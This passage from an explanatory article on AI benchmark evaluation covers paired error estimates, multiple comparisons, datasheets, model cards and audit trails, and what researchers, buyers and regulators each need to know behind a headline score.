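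√(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Two quite different sets of results could lie behind the same headline.

| | Systems that rarely disagree | Systems that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only A passed | 12 | 50 |
| Letters only B passed | 2 | 40 |
| A's lead | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 95% interval | 0.5 to 3.5 | −1.7 to 5.7 |

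When the systems rarely disagree, the paired comparison shows a lead that was not clear from the separate error bars. Fourteen disagreements are few for this formula, but a fair coin would split 14 tosses at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 only about 1.3% of the time. The lead could still easily be chance if the systems often disagree.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of systems and found that the paired error of a difference is usually about as large as one system's own error. By that rule, a two-point lead at this level needs roughly 1,500 items before its interval excludes zero. Running every item several times is often an easier way to reduce this error than finding a thousand more items, because a system's attempts at the same question typically vary more than the choice of questions does. On a coding test with 164 items, Wang estimates that the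 smallest detectable difference falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 when the evaluator also averages over repeated attempts.

Counting how many tests a model wins doesn't show whether chance could explain the differences. In Miller's invented example, "Dreadnought" beats "Galleon" by 3.1 points on one test and 2.7 on another, and loses by 2.5 on a third. Both wins are within the range of chance, but the loss, on a test with 5,000 questions, is not.

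The more systems are compared, the more likely it is that one will appear better than another by chance. Six systems make 15 pairs, so even if all six were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% significance level would produce 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to such cases.

### Datasheets, cards, checklists and audit trails

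Researchers have proposed standard documents for this information since at least 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short description of a trained machine-learning model. Developers adopted model cards widely, and some now run to hundreds of pages.

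Later proposals concentrate on the test itself. In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. In 2025 Bean and colleagues wrote a checklist for benchmark makers and recommended that they publish it with a reason for every item they skip. In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed "no leaderboard without an audit trail".

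| Document | Who writes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The makers of a dataset | Why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, and which uses suit it |
| Model card | The developer of a system | Intended uses, limits, and test results, with separate results for relevant groups |
| 2025 checklist | The makers of a benchmark | A definition of what they measure; control of unrelated skills; representative items; the limits of reused data; contamination checks; statistics; an analysis of errors; an argument for validity |
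| Audit trail | Whoever publishes the scores | What reviewers checked and removed, requirements hidden in the grading, checks for leaked answers, the remaining uncertainty, and a second score on any cleaner subset |

A benchmark's makers can complete the checklist before anyone uses the benchmark, but the audit trail has to cover faults that other people find two years later. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so other people can't calculate the second score. He wants the same rule for companies' internal tests. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal test Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' systems. A reader can conclude at most that OpenAI's newer system did better than its older one.

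Developers' reports fall well short of these standards. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that 23 outside experts had reviewed. Of its 23 criteria, at least one developer fully met eight and partly met another eight. None met the remaining seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing how they tried to get the best performance from the system, and stating what result would have proved their conclusion wrong. The reports came out before the standard, but Reed and colleagues had picked companies that were already unusually open.

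*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 published results, grouped into about 50,000 combinations of system, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same system and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none. These figures may overstate how much goes unreported, because the data came largely from leaderboards and databases. A setting that a developer mentions only in a long report could count as missing, although a reader who has to search for it there is not much better off.

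Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of system and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 52% of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations, the results differed by more than the team's threshold of 5%.

### The headline rewritten

The magazine can now rewrite its headline as a claim that its evidence supports. Suppose the two systems often disagreed, as in the table's second case, and that clerks who didn't know the results later found mistakes in the notes for 15 letters, of which System A had passed five and System B had passed one.

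> On 485 English-language letters from three mail-order companies, System A wrote an acceptable reply to 405 (83.5%) and System B to 399 (82.3%). Each had one attempt per letter in the same harness. A ran at its highest effort setting and cost 40 cents a letter, while B ran at its default and cost 5 cents. A's lead of 1.2 percentage points has a 95% interval from −2.5 to 4.9, so the test does not show which would do better on similar letters. We left out 15 letters with faulty notes.

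The word "better" is gone because the evidence doesn't support it. The magazine can still print a short headline: "Two systems too close to call on customer letters, but one costs eight times as much".

The magazine could make a stronger claim if it ran every letter ten times at equal effort and found a lead of 2 points with an error of 0.8. It could then write that System A would probably answer slightly more letters of this kind in this harness, but not that A is better at correspondence, let alone in general.

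### A researcher, a buyer and a regulator

How much context a reader needs depends on what she can do if the score misleads her. In *Compass and certificate*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks are often talking about different uses. A benchmark used as a compass only has to point the right way, but one used as a certificate has to justify trust.

A researcher who wants to know whether a new method helps needs little context. She needs to test both versions on the same items with the same settings, and to estimate the error in the difference from the paired results. If she is misled by a chance result, she loses some weeks of work. She needs more context if she wants to credit the trained program rather than the harness around it. Hardy and colleagues studied 22 benchmarks for agents and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation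 in scores reflects the differences a reader cares about. The estimates ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems (program and harness together) and from 0.15 to 0.84 for the trained programs alone.

More tasks would hardly help. With endless tasks, the reliability of a ranking of programs approaches

*V* / (*V* + *W*/*h*),

where *V* is the variance between programs, *W* is the variance that comes from some programs suiting some harnesses better, and *h* is the number of harnesses. If *V* and *W* are equal, two harnesses can never give more than 0.67, and four give at most 0.80. Hardy and colleagues found that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the benchmarks they studied by 0.10 at most.

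The lamp company buys a program and a harness together, so this problem matters less to its manager. She mainly needs to know whether the items resemble her letters and what each reply costs. She can find out the rest by trying two systems on a few hundred of her own letters and having a clerk check every reply. A public score only has to be good enough for choosing which two to try.

A regulator who must decide before release can't first try the system out on the public, and if she is wrong, other people bear the consequences. She often has to judge an absolute level, such as whether a system is capable enough to need extra safeguards, and a correct ranking of systems doesn't settle that. Developers also have a reason to aim at whatever threshold she sets. She therefore needs nearly all the context: known defects, the severity of the worst failures, a result from somebody other than the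 developer, and a statement, made before the test, of which result would rule out a danger.

The regulator especially needs to know how hard the evaluator tried, because a low score may only mean a lack of effort. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that without enough effort, an evaluator may miss abilities that a system doesn't display under default settings. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluations are valid and reproducible. Koyejo suggests that if the regulator can't get such evidence, she can look for ways to keep a release controlled and reversible.

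### The case for a headline number

Many people will never read a paragraph like the rewritten claim. Every policy specialist Reuel, Chim and colleagues interviewed said people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. A hospital committee that receives forty scores for each of five systems may put off choosing and keep using something worse than all five.

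A long profile of scores also makes selective quotation easier. If two equally good systems take ten unrelated tests, each vendor has a 99.9% chance of leading on at least one, which it can then advertise. Having everyone agree on a single measure beforehand prevents this. Such agreements seem to be rare. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, no benchmark had an entry in the field for a link to a plan published before the test.

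There are good arguments for a short summary, and a short summary can still include a caveat. The default view in *Evaluation Cards* states in plain language what each benchmark measures, its main caveat, and whom it is for. Researchers can open a second view of the same record that shows the settings and lists the missing fields.

A bare number is enough when the missing context wouldn't change the decision. A developer who tests a new version of the same system every night, on the same items in the same harness, needs only one number to see whether yesterday's change broke something. A buyer can use one to narrow thirty systems to five, since a mistake would do her little harm. One number also suffices when a system leads by far more than chance would explain on everything its users care about, or when the users have agreed on how bad each kind of failure is.

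A headline score is a poor basis for choosing a system when nobody has measured what matters most. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter, who works on AI that writes for patients, says he has repeatedly found that systems produce texts that upset patients. He also describes a journalist who suggested that abilities outside the standard benchmarks seem less interesting and important. A hospital that chose its system by the headline score would find out about the upsetting texts only after patients had received them.
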